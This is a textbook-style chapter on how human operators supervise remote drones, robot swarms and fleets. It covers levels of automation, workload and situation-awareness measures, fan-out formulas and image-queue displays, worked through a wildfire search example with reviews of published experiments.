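# Human control of robots, swarms and autonomous fleets: remote sensing, supervision and delegated objectives

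## The four roles of a human in charge of remote machines

Drones, underwater vehicles, warehouse robots and driverless taxis often work out of sight of their operators. An operator is a person responsible for one or more remote machines, who observes the scene and acts on it through a communication link. Some of the earliest remote machines were mechanical arms for handling nuclear waste, which copied a person's hand movements in real time. Sheridan (2016), in *Human–Robot Interaction*, traces the development from those arms to robots that run artificial intelligence under human supervision.

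The number of machines per person is also meant to rise. *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* (Cook and Smallman, 2013) describes a US Department of Defense plan to turn the operator of a single vehicle into the manager of several vehicles and missions, with one person and a suite of automation doing the work of two or three people. Cook and Smallman doubted that the equipment was ready. At the time, the Air Force's three largest types of uncrewed aircraft had 9.31 accidents per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 3.03 for its whole fleet. These figures are more than a decade old and do not separate operator error from mechanical failure, so they are weak evidence about human control.

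Suppose a wildfire has burnt a forest, and one operator at its edge is searching for missing people with twelve drones that carry colour and thermal cameras. Smoke hides parts of the ground, some stumps are still warm enough to look like bodies on a thermal image, and the radio link fades in the valleys.

### Four roles, defined by three questions

What does the operator perceive? What can the operator command? What do the machines decide alone? The answers define four roles.

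| Role | What the operator perceives | What the operator can command | What the machines decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Images, sound and readings from a distant scene | Where to look and how closely; what the finding is | How to hold position and keep the sensor steady |
| Swarm control | The group's position, shape and spread | The group as a whole: its direction, spacing or area | Each robot's own movements, by local rules |
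| Fleet oversight | The status of many separate tasks, with alerts and requests | Single machines: approve, answer, redirect, stop | The routine conduct of each task |
| Objective delegation | Progress towards a result | The result, the limits and the priorities | Which machine does what, where and in which order |

Remote sensing here means perceiving and judging a distant scene through the machines' sensors, whether on a satellite or on a drone ten metres up. In the forest, one drone hovers over a ravine while the operator studies a warm patch, asks for a second angle and decides whether the patch is a person.

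A swarm is many robots whose group behaviour arises from local rules, such as "keep twenty metres from your nearest neighbour". For example, an operator draws a line along a ridge, and twelve drones spread out and sweep it without being told individually where to fly.

The machines in a fleet have separate tasks, and each can run alone. Each drone now has its own strip of forest, and the operator watches a status board. When one drone stops in front of a column of smoke and sends a request, the operator checks its camera feed, steers it around the smoke and returns to the board.

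Under objective delegation, the operator specifies the desired result and its limits and leaves the method to the machines. The operator might instruct a group of drones to finish searching the square kilometre around the last telephone signal by dark, cover the streams twice and keep two drones in reserve. Software divides the area among the drones and revises the plan when a battery runs low.

One system can offer several of these roles. *MOSAIC* (2026) describes a team of different robots with three levels of control. At the driver level, the operator steers a single robot from the mission control station. At the task level, the operator sends a robot to a chosen position, triggers a ready-made behaviour, or picks a measuring position while the robot pauses its own mission. At the mission level, the operator works with points of interest on the site, and each type of point stands for an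 objective that the robots carry out as tasks. The robots run by themselves whenever possible and drop to a lower level when they need help. This spares the operator routine work, but the operator tends to face the most demanding form of control when something has already gone wrong.

### Supervisory control and direct teleoperation

Teleoperation, as Sheridan (1989) uses the word, extends a person's ability to sense and manipulate by connecting them, over a communication link, to artificial sensors and actuators. In direct teleoperation, the connection is continuous and the operator is part of the control loop. They see an error, move a stick, see the effect and correct again. Delay seriously disrupts this loop. If a signal takes one second each way, the operator sees the effect of a movement two seconds after making it. An operator who corrects at a normal pace will overshoot, correct the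 overshoot and make the machine oscillate. The usual remedy is to make a small move and wait to see its effect, which is safe but very slow.

Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define supervisory control as the human activity of "initiating, monitoring, and adjusting processes in systems that are otherwise automatically controlled". The machine's computer runs the control loop, reading the sensors, comparing the readings with a target and correcting the difference many times a second. The person sets goals and limits, watches, and steps in. Delay still slows assigning new tasks and checking results, but it no longer makes the machine unstable.

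A person supervising a remote machine plans the work, instructs the computer, monitors it and intervenes by taking back control. To remove a nut from a bolt with a remote arm, a direct teleoperator makes every turn by hand. A supervisor places the gripper on the nut once, records the position, sets a gripping force and gives the computer a short program: turn half a revolution, pull gently, and if the pull meets resistance, return and turn again. The supervisor then watches for problems the program does not cover, such as a nut that has rusted in place. The person and computer can also share control of a task, with the person guiding the arm while the computer limits the force.

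The two forms coexist in current practice. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) lists manual and supervisory control under a single heading, "range of control", and calls for the operator to be able to use every option the system offers. In the forest, an operator who takes manual control of one drone to fly it under the branches of a fallen tree becomes a direct teleoperator of that drone. Meanwhile, the other eleven must continue under supervisory control or hover.

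Cook and Smallman studied what such a supervisor would need by interviewing 27 experts on uncrewed systems in stages, using the results of each stage to shape the next. They focused on monitoring and detecting problems, which they consider the most complex parts of supervisory control, and concluded that existing displays did not meet even the needs of the time. Their findings rest on the experts' expectations, since nobody supervised vehicles as part of the study. They also assumed that vehicles would improve while their supervisors' attention and memory would not, and that assumption has held up.

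### Levels of automation, and the difference between approval and veto

Between an arm that copies a hand and a drone that plans its own search lie many intermediate arrangements. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, put them in order in a report on underwater search, recovery and manipulation. Their scale has ten levels, which in their familiar later form run roughly as follows:

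1. The person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time for a veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always informs the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts and informs the person on request.
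9. The computer acts and informs the person if it judges this necessary.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the operator is too busy to respond or the link is broken. At level 5 the machine does not act, because a human must approve each action, but at level 6 it goes ahead, because the human can only veto.

Suppose that each of the twelve drones proposes an action after a minute of work and that the operator needs ten seconds to judge a proposal. If every action needs approval, the drones complete a total of six actions a minute, and each drone waits an average of one minute for every minute it works. If the operator has only a veto with a short time limit, the drones never wait long, but twelve proposals arrive each minute and half of them pass unreviewed. It therefore makes sense to require approval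 for irreversible actions and to use a veto for frequent actions with small consequences. The choice also affects fan-out, the number of machines one person can manage at a required level of performance.

An override gives the person even less control. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) defines a level 3 agent as one that is autonomous in some conditions and can decide when to hand control back, and a level 4 agent as one that is continuously autonomous but that a human can override. Neither level guarantees that the machine will pause before it acts, so the operator has to notice the action while it is under way, which is hard for someone who is also watching eleven other drones.

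### Why one scale cannot describe all four roles

The ten levels describe how one person and one computer divide one decision. They have little to offer on who gathers information and who interprets it, which is most of the work in remote sensing. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by splitting a task into four functions:

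- information acquisition: sensing and recording;
- information analysis: working out what the data mean;
- decision and action selection: choosing what to do;
- action implementation: doing it.

Each function can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system has a profile of four levels that a single average would obscure. In one version of the forest search, acquisition is almost fully automatic, because the drones fly and film by themselves. Analysis is half automatic, with software marking warm patches. The operator alone decides which patch is a person. Implementation is automatic again, since a drone lowers a radio beacon on command. According to Parasuraman and colleagues, these levels need careful choice because automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. A designer who automates the marking of warm patches gives the operator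 the new job of judging the software's marks and wondering what it missed.

The four functions suit remote sensing well. The other roles need further information that neither scheme contains:

- In swarm control the answer depends on the unit. A single drone chooses its own turns with no human say, at level 10, while the group goes exactly where the operator points.
- In fleet oversight the level differs between machines and from one minute to the next. One drone waits for approval while eleven work without it.
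- In objective delegation the size of the thing handed over matters most. "Turn ten degrees left" and "search this valley" can both be proposals at level 5, and approving the second gives away far more.

The vocabulary is as unstable as the scales. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* summarises another ten-level scheme, from manual control to full automation, in which supervisory control is only the second-to-last level. Sheridan and Hennessy's definition of the term is much broader and even includes a person who approves every step. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), which compares defence and transport, argues for classifying what the human does instead of relying on the vague notion of autonomy, because rules and standards can apply to a person's actions. The three questions that define the four roles also concern what the human does, so an observer can answer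 them by watching an operator at work, without first deciding how autonomous the machine is.

### Situation awareness and workload

Whether a person can perform a role depends on two conditions that researchers try to measure. One is situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. An operator who sees that drone nine has 22 per cent of its charge has reached the first level. The second is realising that this charge will not cover both the rest of the drone's strip and the flight home against the wind. The third is foreseeing that the search line will have a gap over the stream in about four minutes, which an operator can fail to do even after reading every number on the display correctly.

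The best-known way to measure situation awareness is the freeze probe. The experimenter stops a simulated mission without warning, blanks the screens and asks the operator questions such as where drone nine is or which drone will have to land first. The experimenter then checks the answers against the simulator's record, so the score does not depend on how well operators think they are doing. The method does not work with real drones, because they cannot be frozen in flight. It also tests memory, and an operator who can find a battery level on the screen in half a second has little reason to memorise it. Finally, repeated questions about batteries teach operators to watch them more closely.

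*Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues, 2018) describes a less intrusive approach, which infers situation awareness from task progress and the operator's sensitivity to changes in the task. This works in a live mission. But capable drones can find a missing person even when their operator has lost track of half the drones, so task progress can overstate the operator's awareness.

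Workload is the share of a person's mental capacity that a task takes up. The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After the task the operator rates six items from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, own performance, effort and frustration. The operator then goes through all fifteen possible pairs of items and picks from each pair the one that contributed more to the workload. If *r* is the rating of an item and *w* the number of times the operator picked it, the overall score is

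W = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15.

Many researchers skip the pairs and take the plain average of the ratings. Either way, the operator rates the session from memory, and the ratings are reduced to one number. Twenty-five quiet minutes and five desperate ones can produce the same score as half an hour of steady work, although the operator is most likely to miss a body in the ash during those five minutes.

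Physiological signals can help show how an operator's workload changes during a task. Damacharla and colleagues list stress hormones in blood, saliva and urine, fluctuations in the heartbeat, and eye tracking, which records how long the gaze rests on each area of the display. Their review notes that stress can be physical or mental and that both may indicate workload. This makes such measures hard to interpret, because a pulse rises with fear, heat or climbing as well as with a difficult decision. Hormone levels change too slowly to show the response to a single alarm. Eye tracking shows where the gaze fell, but people can look straight at a warning without taking it in.

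Operators can lose awareness of what the vehicles are doing when they are overloaded, but also when they have almost nothing to do, because attention and skill both fade when automation does the work. Cook and Smallman repeat the common description of automation as a "double-edged sword" that can lower workload while weakening awareness. A drop in NASA-TLX workload scores alone therefore does not show whether an operator was comfortable or had lost track of the vehicles. Damacharla and colleagues found no agreed set of benchmark measures in the field, which makes comparing studies even harder.

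### Teammates or tools

Much of the literature calls these arrangements "human-machine teaming", though the word "teaming" is disputed. In *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) argue that machines "must act as effective teammates rather than mere tools". They define teaming as a partnership between humans and machines towards a shared objective. They emphasise a shared mental model, a common understanding of the task and of who does what, which reduces miscommunication. In practice, a drone that leaves its strip because it has detected a rucksack should report that it has left, so that the operator and the other drones can cover the gap.

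Looser definitions of a team would include most supervised robots. Damacharla and colleagues require only at least one human, one machine, common goals and a two-way flow of information. They suggest that their best example may be a 2005 chess competition that two inexperienced players won with the help of three PCs, though a sceptic could call that the skilled use of three tools.

The field's older vocabulary tends to treat the machine as a tool. In Sheridan's definition of teleoperation, the machine is an extension of the person. Cook and Smallman's supervisor has to keep automation in check and make up for its limitations, although they also want humans and automation to cooperate. The strongest argument for this view concerns responsibility. A drone cannot share the blame for a missed casualty as a human teammate can, so calling it a teammate may hide the fact that all the responsibility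 rests with people. The word may also lead operators to expect common sense from a machine that has none.

Part of the disagreement disappears once we specify whose relation to the machine we mean. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) distinguishes AI tools that help people cooperate, such as language translation, from AI agents that must themselves cooperate with others, such as self-driving vehicles. A self-driving car has to infer what other road users intend, signal what it will do, and then do it. But to the person supervising it remotely, the same car can still be equipment they control.

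Some design requirements apply whether the machine is regarded as a teammate or a tool. For example, *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* includes the requirement that the system indicate whether the human or the system is expected to perform a particular operation at a specific time. The two views differ on how to interpret a refusal. If the operator orders a drone down into thick smoke and it stays where it is, a person who regards it as a teammate will treat the refusal as a judgement to weigh, while someone who regards it as a tool will see a limit that a designer built in and must answer for.

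## How many machines one person can manage

Whether one operator can manage twelve drones searching a forest depends on how long each drone can search by itself and how much of the operator's time it takes when it cannot. In 2003 and 2004, computer scientists at Brigham Young University combined these two durations in a formula for fan-out, the number of machines one person can manage at once. The formula gives an upper limit for favourable conditions, and operators may manage far fewer.

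### The basic formula

Neglect time is how long a machine works acceptably without human attention. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure it from a curve of the robot's effectiveness over time. A robot tends to be most effective just after it receives instructions, then becomes less effective as it drifts off course, meets obstacles or finishes its instructions. The experimenter chooses a minimum acceptable effectiveness, and the neglect time ends when the curve drops below it. Interaction time is how long a person must attend to the machine to restore acceptable performance.

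Olsen and Goodrich then calculate the fraction of the operator's time that one robot takes up, which they call robot attention demand:

attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

Suppose a drone can search its strip of forest for 240 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. Its attention demand is 30/270, or one ninth. Nine such drones would take up all of the operator's time, so fan-out is the inverse of attention demand:

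fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

240 / 30 + 1 = 9

The "plus one" is the drone the operator is helping while the other eight search alone. After the operator has spent 30 seconds on each of those eight, 240 seconds have passed and the first drone needs help again.

With all twelve drones in the air, a full round takes 360 seconds. Each drone searches for 240 seconds, waits 90 seconds for its turn and then gets 30 seconds of the operator's attention. If drones hover for the 120 seconds they aren't searching, an average of eight are searching at any moment. With nine drones the average is also eight, so the last three contribute nothing. Experimenters can use this plateau to measure fan-out by adding robots until the team's performance stops improving. The method is realistic but slow, because every team size needs many trials.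 A quicker method is to give the operator more robots than anyone could use and count at regular intervals how many are working.

Most operators have other work besides managing robots. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, treat managing several robots as one case of multitasking, in which the operator can spend the time one robot doesn't need on other robots or on a different task. If the operator in the forest spends a third of the time studying warm patches on thermal images, only two thirds remain for the drones, and the operator can manage six instead of nine.

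### Tests with simulated robots

Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, first tried to measure neglect time in advance. They placed simulated robots at random points, gave them random goals and timed how long they made progress. The results were much too high. In real use, people redirected a robot as soon as they saw it heading for a dead end, and they gave short, safe goals to robots they did not trust. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command:

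fan-out = activity time / interaction time

If a drone keeps searching while the operator attends to it, its activity time is 270 seconds and its fan-out is nine, as before. If it hovers during that time, its activity time is 240 seconds and its fan-out is eight. The operator can still keep nine drones in rotation, but only eight of them are searching at once.

Olsen and Wood tested the equation by having people search mazes for ten targets with up to eighteen robots. The simple robots stopped at the first obstacle, the bouncing robots tried to get around it, and the planning robots detected obstacles within a set radius and planned a path. All three types had the same controls. Groups of eight people raced each other for cash prizes, because some earlier participants had taken their payment without trying hard. The researchers measured fan-out as the average number of active robots.

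| Robot | 35% obstacles | 22% obstacles | 35% obstacles, smaller display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bouncing | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Planning | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

Reducing the number of obstacles raised the fan-out of the planning robots by 78 per cent, although the robots and controls stayed the same. A smaller display, which forced people to scroll, lowered it by 22 per cent. Fan-out therefore depends on the robot, task, interface and person together, so a manufacturer cannot list it as a fixed specification of a drone.

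These results support the equation only indirectly. Olsen and Wood could not time interactions because most of an interaction takes place in the operator's head. They instead calculated interaction time by dividing activity time by fan-out, and checked that it stayed about the same for all three types of robot. It did on the large display. On the small one, interaction time for the simple robots differed from that for the other two types, apparently because people steering almost one robot at a time spent their effort entering commands and did very little planning.

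Another of their tests shows why a high fan-out is a poor goal in itself, since an operator can raise it by slowing the robots down. Bouncing robots had a fan-out of 4.44 at the lowest speed setting but only 1.62 at five times that speed, because a fast robot reaches the next obstacle sooner. Yet if the settings are proportional to real speed, 1.62 fast robots cover about 80 per cent more ground than 4.44 slow ones.

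### Waiting for an operator

The basic formula holds only if every machine gets attention at the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, describe three reasons why an uncrewed aircraft may have to wait:

- The operator is attending to it but is still working out what is wrong and what to do.
- The operator is busy with another aircraft, so it waits in a queue.
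- The operator has lost situation awareness and has not noticed that it needs help.

Interaction time already includes the operator's thinking time. Cummings and Mitchell add the other two delays to it:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone in the forest waits an average of 30 seconds, either in the queue or unnoticed, one person can manage 240 / (30 + 30) + 1 = 5 drones instead of nine.

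The correction arguably penalizes queues too heavily. When drone nine waits because the operator is helping drone four, the formula has already counted those seconds as drone four's interaction time. Waiting does more harm when the operator hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell recorded this kind of waiting when an aircraft needed help and the operator was doing nothing, so no other aircraft benefited from the delay.

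Their experiment had twelve participants. Nine had piloting experience, but none had operated uncrewed aircraft in service. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each supervised four simulated aircraft that attacked air-defence targets on a fixed schedule. Three people worked from a table of times, three from a graphical timeline, and three from a timeline that also warned of busy periods and recommended changes. For the remaining three, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that called for a new plan and one with thirteen.

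For the busier session, the corrected formula gave capacities 36 to 67 per cent lower than the basic formula did. The difference was smallest with automatic firing. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of the waiting in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one.

More help from the computer did not always reduce the waiting. Operators who received recommendations fixated on smoothing out busy periods the computer predicted, and lost track of what their aircraft were doing at the time. Following a recommendation removed one scheduling conflict but sometimes created another. In the busier session, their aircraft spent significantly more time waiting unnoticed than those of operators with automatic firing, and Cummings and Mitchell concluded that the operators who received recommendations were not effectively controlling even their four aircraft.

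Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are very uncertain, as Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge. Everyone in the experiment supervised four aircraft, and the drop in capacity was calculated from their waiting times, not observed in larger fleets. The finding that unnoticed problems can cause more delay than queues is more reliable, because it is based on recorded times and appeared in both sessions.

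Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In the example, an operator is busy all the time with nine drones, 78 per cent of the time with seven and 67 per cent with six. A 70 per cent limit alone would therefore restrict the search to six drones, before any allowance for waiting. When Whetten, Goodrich and Guo simulated several operators working together, the operators also seemed to be more effective below their maximum load.

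### Where the assumptions fail

Both versions of the formula assume that the machines are independent. Drones that search separate strips nearly are, but if drone five flies above a ridge to relay radio signals for three drones in the valley behind it, the operator has four drones to deal with when its battery runs low. Machines can also get in each other's way. Olsen and Wood originally started all their robots in one corner of the maze, and the crowding produced a low fan-out that had little to do with the operator. Spreading the robots around the edge solved the problem in the simulation, but a real search team may be unable to do this if there is only one road into the forest.

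Interaction time tends to rise with the number of machines. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and expressing the plan as a command. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots to look through. In the forest example, an operator could manage nine drones if the interaction time stayed at 30 seconds, but only six if every drone after the first added two seconds to it. Olsen and Wood found a trend in this direction, with the calculated effort per interaction rising from 2.53 to 3.51 as the fan-out of the bouncing robots rose from 1.62 to 4.44.

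Switching between machines also takes time. When an operator turns from drone three to drone eight, they have to work out where drone eight is, what lies behind its camera and what it was trying to do. Olsen and Goodrich suspected that this delay is the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are, and that it gets worse when the robots have different abilities. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, a 2018 review by Hussein and Abbass, links frequent task switching with slower responses and more errors. The formula includes the lost seconds if interaction time starts when the operator turns to the drone, but it has no term for errors. Researchers also struggle to measure switching time separately. Cummings and Mitchell could tell from cursor movements which aircraft a person was working on, but not when that person had understood its situation.

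The performance threshold is the most arbitrary part of the calculation. If the incident commander accepts a rougher search, so that a drone may go 360 seconds without attention instead of 240, fan-out rises from nine to thirteen and the same operator can manage all twelve drones. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, object to the fixed threshold for a different reason. An operator with a quiet minute can spend longer on one robot, bring it well above the threshold and then leave it alone for longer when things get busy. They also point to experiments in which performance per robot declined smoothly as teams grew, with no sudden drop at the calculated fan-out. Nine is therefore the point beyond which extra drones are no longer worth adding under one particular standard, and an operator given a tenth will probably do a slightly worse job with all ten.

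### Command complexity

The formula also presupposes that the operator deals with machines one by one. Sycara and Lewis borrow a measure from computer science to describe cases where this does not hold. Command complexity is the way an operator's effort grows with the number of robots, n. They distinguish three types:

- Constant effort, written O(1): the operator draws a search area on a map, and the same drawing commands five robots or fifty.
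- Proportional effort, written O(n): the operator sets a route for each robot, so twice as many robots take twice as much work.
- Effort that grows faster than the number of robots, written O(>n): the robots depend on each other, so every correction creates a need for others.

Their example of the last type is two robots pushing a box. When one pushes its corner, the box turns and the operator has to move the other robot to straighten it, and then the first needs attention again. A search operator who sets every drone's route by hand has a similar problem when several drones must reach a cliff at the same moment to film it from different sides, because delaying one means delaying the rest. Sycara and Lewis expected this form of control to be extremely difficult even with few robots, and focused their own research on the other two types.

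The four roles occupy different places on this scale, although each can slip into a more demanding one.

| Role | How effort usually grows | What makes it grow faster |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | In proportion to the scenes that need a judgement | Comparing scenes, for instance to decide whether two drones have filmed the same person |
| Swarm control | Hardly at all for a command to the whole group | Rescuing individual robots that have become separated |
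| Fleet oversight | In proportion to the machines, each with its own requests | Machines that block each other or share a resource |
| Objective delegation | Hardly at all for stating the objective | Repairing a failed plan by hand |

Fan-out fits fleet oversight best, because the operator attends to each machine separately. It makes little sense for a command to a swarm. Drawing a line along a ridge takes perhaps ten seconds whether 12 drones follow it or 120, so there is no interaction time per drone to divide by. The limit must come from something else, such as the radio network or the operator's ability to see what the group is doing.

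When one person combines roles, the workload again depends on the number of machines. If the 120 drones along the ridge cover ten times as much ground as twelve, they will also film about ten times as many warm stumps, and someone has to tell the stumps from people. Commanding the group still takes ten seconds, but judging its images takes about ten times as much work. In fleet oversight and remote sensing, more operators can share requests and images that are independent of each other. A second person helps much less when all the decisions depend on each other, because the two also have to coordinate.

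### Why published ratios cannot be compared

In a field experiment in November 2021, one user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes the system, which the defence company Northrop Grumman developed for a swarm programme of the US military research agency DARPA. By contrast, *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022) cites studies in which operators tracking targets found three or more vehicles difficult to manage. In earlier simulations, Cummings and Mitchell found ranges of one to twelve aircraft and one to eight ground vehicles per person.

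These figures need not contradict each other, because the operators were doing different jobs. The user with 174 vehicles gave high-level commands to groups, and software turned those commands into actions for each vehicle. Someone who tracks targets has to look at the view from each vehicle. The difference between 174 vehicles and three therefore doesn't show that one system is 58 times better than the other. An agent-to-operator ratio is useful only with a description of the operator's task, including the judgements left to other people or to nobody. The ratio also leaves out everyone who launches, recovers and repairs the machines.

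A count of controlled vehicles also needs a threshold for what counts as control. "Controlled" can mean that the vehicles responded to commands, that they completed the mission, or that they completed it with no more errors than a larger crew would have made. An employer who wants to know whether one person can replace three needs a count based on the last of these. Taranta and colleagues report the 174 vehicles to demonstrate their own system, so the figure is good evidence that one person can direct that many vehicles at once, but weak evidence of how well that person supervised any of them.

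The length of a test matters because many staffing questions depend on rare events. Suppose a drone has a serious fault once in 100 flight hours. A half-hour test with nine drones covers 4.5 flight hours, so about nineteen in twenty such tests would end without a fault, and the operator would look comfortable in most of them. Over a ten-hour search with the same nine drones, at least one fault is more likely than not, and by then the operator is also tired or has had long stretches with little to do. The sessions in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment lasted 30 minutes, and nobody in Olsen and Wood's early tests worked for more than two hours.

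*Teammates Instead of Tools* argues that research should turn from how many agents a person can manage to how people and agents can work together effectively. That is reasonable, because the number depends strongly on how the work is divided. But whoever staffs a control room still has to decide how many people it needs, and a ratio reported with its task, threshold and duration is better than none.

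The experiments are also old, which is another reason for caution. The robots of 2004 existed only in a simulation where nothing crashed, and the simplest of them stopped at the first obstacle. A drone that finds its own way between trees can work alone for much longer, so neither the 9.09 of the maze tests nor the four aircraft of 2008 is a limit for current machines. But longer neglect times make waiting more important. If better software lets each drone in the forest search for 480 seconds instead of 240, the basic formula gives seventeen drones, or nine when the 30 seconds of waiting are included. If the operator also becomes less attentive because the drones rarely need help, and the average wait grows to 90 seconds, the result is 480 / (30 + 90) + 1 = 5, the same number as before the improvement.

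## Seeing and judging through the machines' sensors

When a drone searches alone for eight minutes, somebody still has to judge eight minutes of footage. Better autonomy therefore shifts the operator's work from steering machines to judging what they record. Judging a scene through a distant machine's sensors is harder than doing so on the spot, because information is lost at every step between the scene and the operator.

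### From the scene to a decision

Suppose drone seven flies 60 metres above a ravine where a person lies under a half-burnt fir. Its thermal camera records a 60-metre-wide strip of ground in 640 columns of pixels, so each pixel covers about nine centimetres. The person is about 18 pixels long and five wide, and branches hide half of that area. The image has no depth, so a warm patch on the ground looks much like one on a trunk three metres up. A rucksack 40 metres away, which would have settled whether the patch was a person, is outside the frame. Researchers call this narrow view the keyhole effect.

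Software on the drone then discards most of the frames because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. It may keep the sharpest frame and lose context, such as the fact that the patch moved slightly between two frames.

The radio link removes more detail. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) puts the average bandwidth available for remote operation over 4G at 3 to 8 megabits per second. If all twelve drones share one such connection, each gets between 0.25 and 0.67 megabits per second, and the video needs heavy compression. Compression most affects small details, such as a person 18 pixels long. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which strong compression significantly slowed operators' reactions. Milder compression did not measurably slow their reactions, but the operators still felt hampered.

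At the control station, the frame appears as one of twelve small pictures, and north may be at the bottom. The operator has to rotate the view mentally to match it to the map, then decide whether the patch is a person, a stump or unclear. Lewis, Wang and colleagues note in *Asynchronous Displays for multi-UV Search Tasks* that people find the rotation difficult and make errors even with a single aerial camera.

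If a patch in the image is unclear, the operator sends the drone back to view it from a second angle. This restores some depth and context but takes time. If 40 seconds pass between the two views, a survivor walking away at one metre per second will be 40 metres from the patch. Another look is often the only remedy, because software can sharpen a picture but cannot recover what the camera never recorded.

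### Live video and image queues

An operator with twelve live streams can look closely at only one at a time. If a person is in drone three's view for eight seconds while the operator is watching drone seven, the operator misses them. Lewis and colleagues call this problem overload. They distinguish it from fusion, the work of piecing together overlapping views, such as realising that two drones have filmed the same warm patch from opposite sides.

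Between 2008 and 2011, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University studied how people control simulated ground robots searching for victims in damaged buildings. In *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*, Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues (2009) gave people teams of four, eight or twelve robots. When participants had to both direct the robots and search the video, they did better with eight robots than with four, but worse with twelve. Their workload rose with each increase in team size. In *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010) concluded that navigation limited performance more than visual search did. They recommended automating the driving and leaving people to identify victims.

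The group's first alternative to live video was a set of still panoramas. Operators chose where the robots would stop and turn their cameras, then looked through the stored pictures at their own pace. In a four-robot test with 21 people, *Synchronous vs. Asynchronous Video in Multi-Robot Search* (Velagapudi, Wang and colleagues) found that people located about five victims with live video and four with panoramas. The researchers suspected that panoramas would do better with larger robot teams. *Scaling Effects for Streaming Videos vs. Static panorama in Multi-Robot Search* (Velagapudi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) tested this with 29 people. With four, eight and twelve robots, panorama users marked an average of 5.36, 5.50 and 4.71 victims to within two metres, while live-video users marked 4.80, 7.07 and 4.73. Panoramas had no advantage with twelve robots. They spared operators from constantly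 switching between streams, but operators still had to plan every route, and the display discarded everything the robots filmed between stops.

Wang, Kolling and colleagues, in *Scalable Target Detection for Large Robot Teams*, automated both the routes and the choice of pictures. Their image queue stores every video frame with the robot's position and a laser scan, and works out which part of the map the frame shows. It then ranks each frame by the area that the operator has not yet seen in another picture. If a(I) is the area visible in image I, and S is the set of images already viewed, the score is

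u(I) = area of a(I) that lies outside a(I′) for every I′ in S.

An image that shows 400 square metres, 300 of them already seen, scores 100 for the new area and ranks below an image that shows 150 square metres, all of them new. The operator views the highest-ranked images, marks any victims, and can call up other pictures taken nearby. In the researchers' tests, after 15 minutes of exploration, the top ten images covered 70 per cent of the area the robots had filmed, and the top hundred covered 90 per cent. However, the score depends on area rather than detail, so a wide view in which a body is tiny can outrank a close one.

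Thirty-two people with no experience controlling robots then searched a simulated office hall of about 5,000 square metres for 100 victims. Each person had twelve robots that explored autonomously, and spent 15 minutes using live video and 15 minutes using the queue.

| Average per session | Live video | Image queue |
|---|---|---|
| Victims found | 9.10 | 8.51 |
| Victims filmed but not marked | 9.34 | 7.48 |
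| Wrong marks | 2.4 | 1 |
| Times the operator took manual control of a robot | 21.24 | 4.97 |

The difference in victims found was not statistically significant, but the other three differences were. Participants also reported lower workload with the queue. The lower number of missed victims, which Wang and colleagues emphasise, overstates the improvement because fewer victims were filmed with the queue. Adding the victims found to those missed gives about 18.4 filmed per session with live video and 16.0 with the queue. The share missed was 51 per cent with live video and 47 per cent with the queue. The queue's clearer benefits are that participants made fewer wrong marks and needed to steer robots by hand much less.

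The expected advantage for larger teams has not appeared either. Lewis and colleagues reviewed the whole series, including a display that projects video from aircraft onto a three-dimensional terrain model. Twelve users placed marks more accurately with this display than with live video, but doubling the number of aircraft from 11 to 22 did not improve their performance. Lewis and colleagues remained confident in the reasoning for larger teams but acknowledged that they had not demonstrated it.

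Queues should also make it easier to share work, because any free operator can judge a stored picture. But in an earlier test of shared control (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009, *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control*), two operators who shared 24 robots searched slightly less ground than two who had twelve each, and found no more victims. Those operators also had to direct the robots, so the result is weak evidence about people who only judge pictures.

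None of the victims in the queue experiments moved. With a queue, an operator may see a picture several minutes after a drone took it. The delay matters little if the victim is unconscious, but it can send rescuers to the wrong place if the victim is walking. A forest search would therefore need live video for people who may be moving, and a time and position on every stored image.

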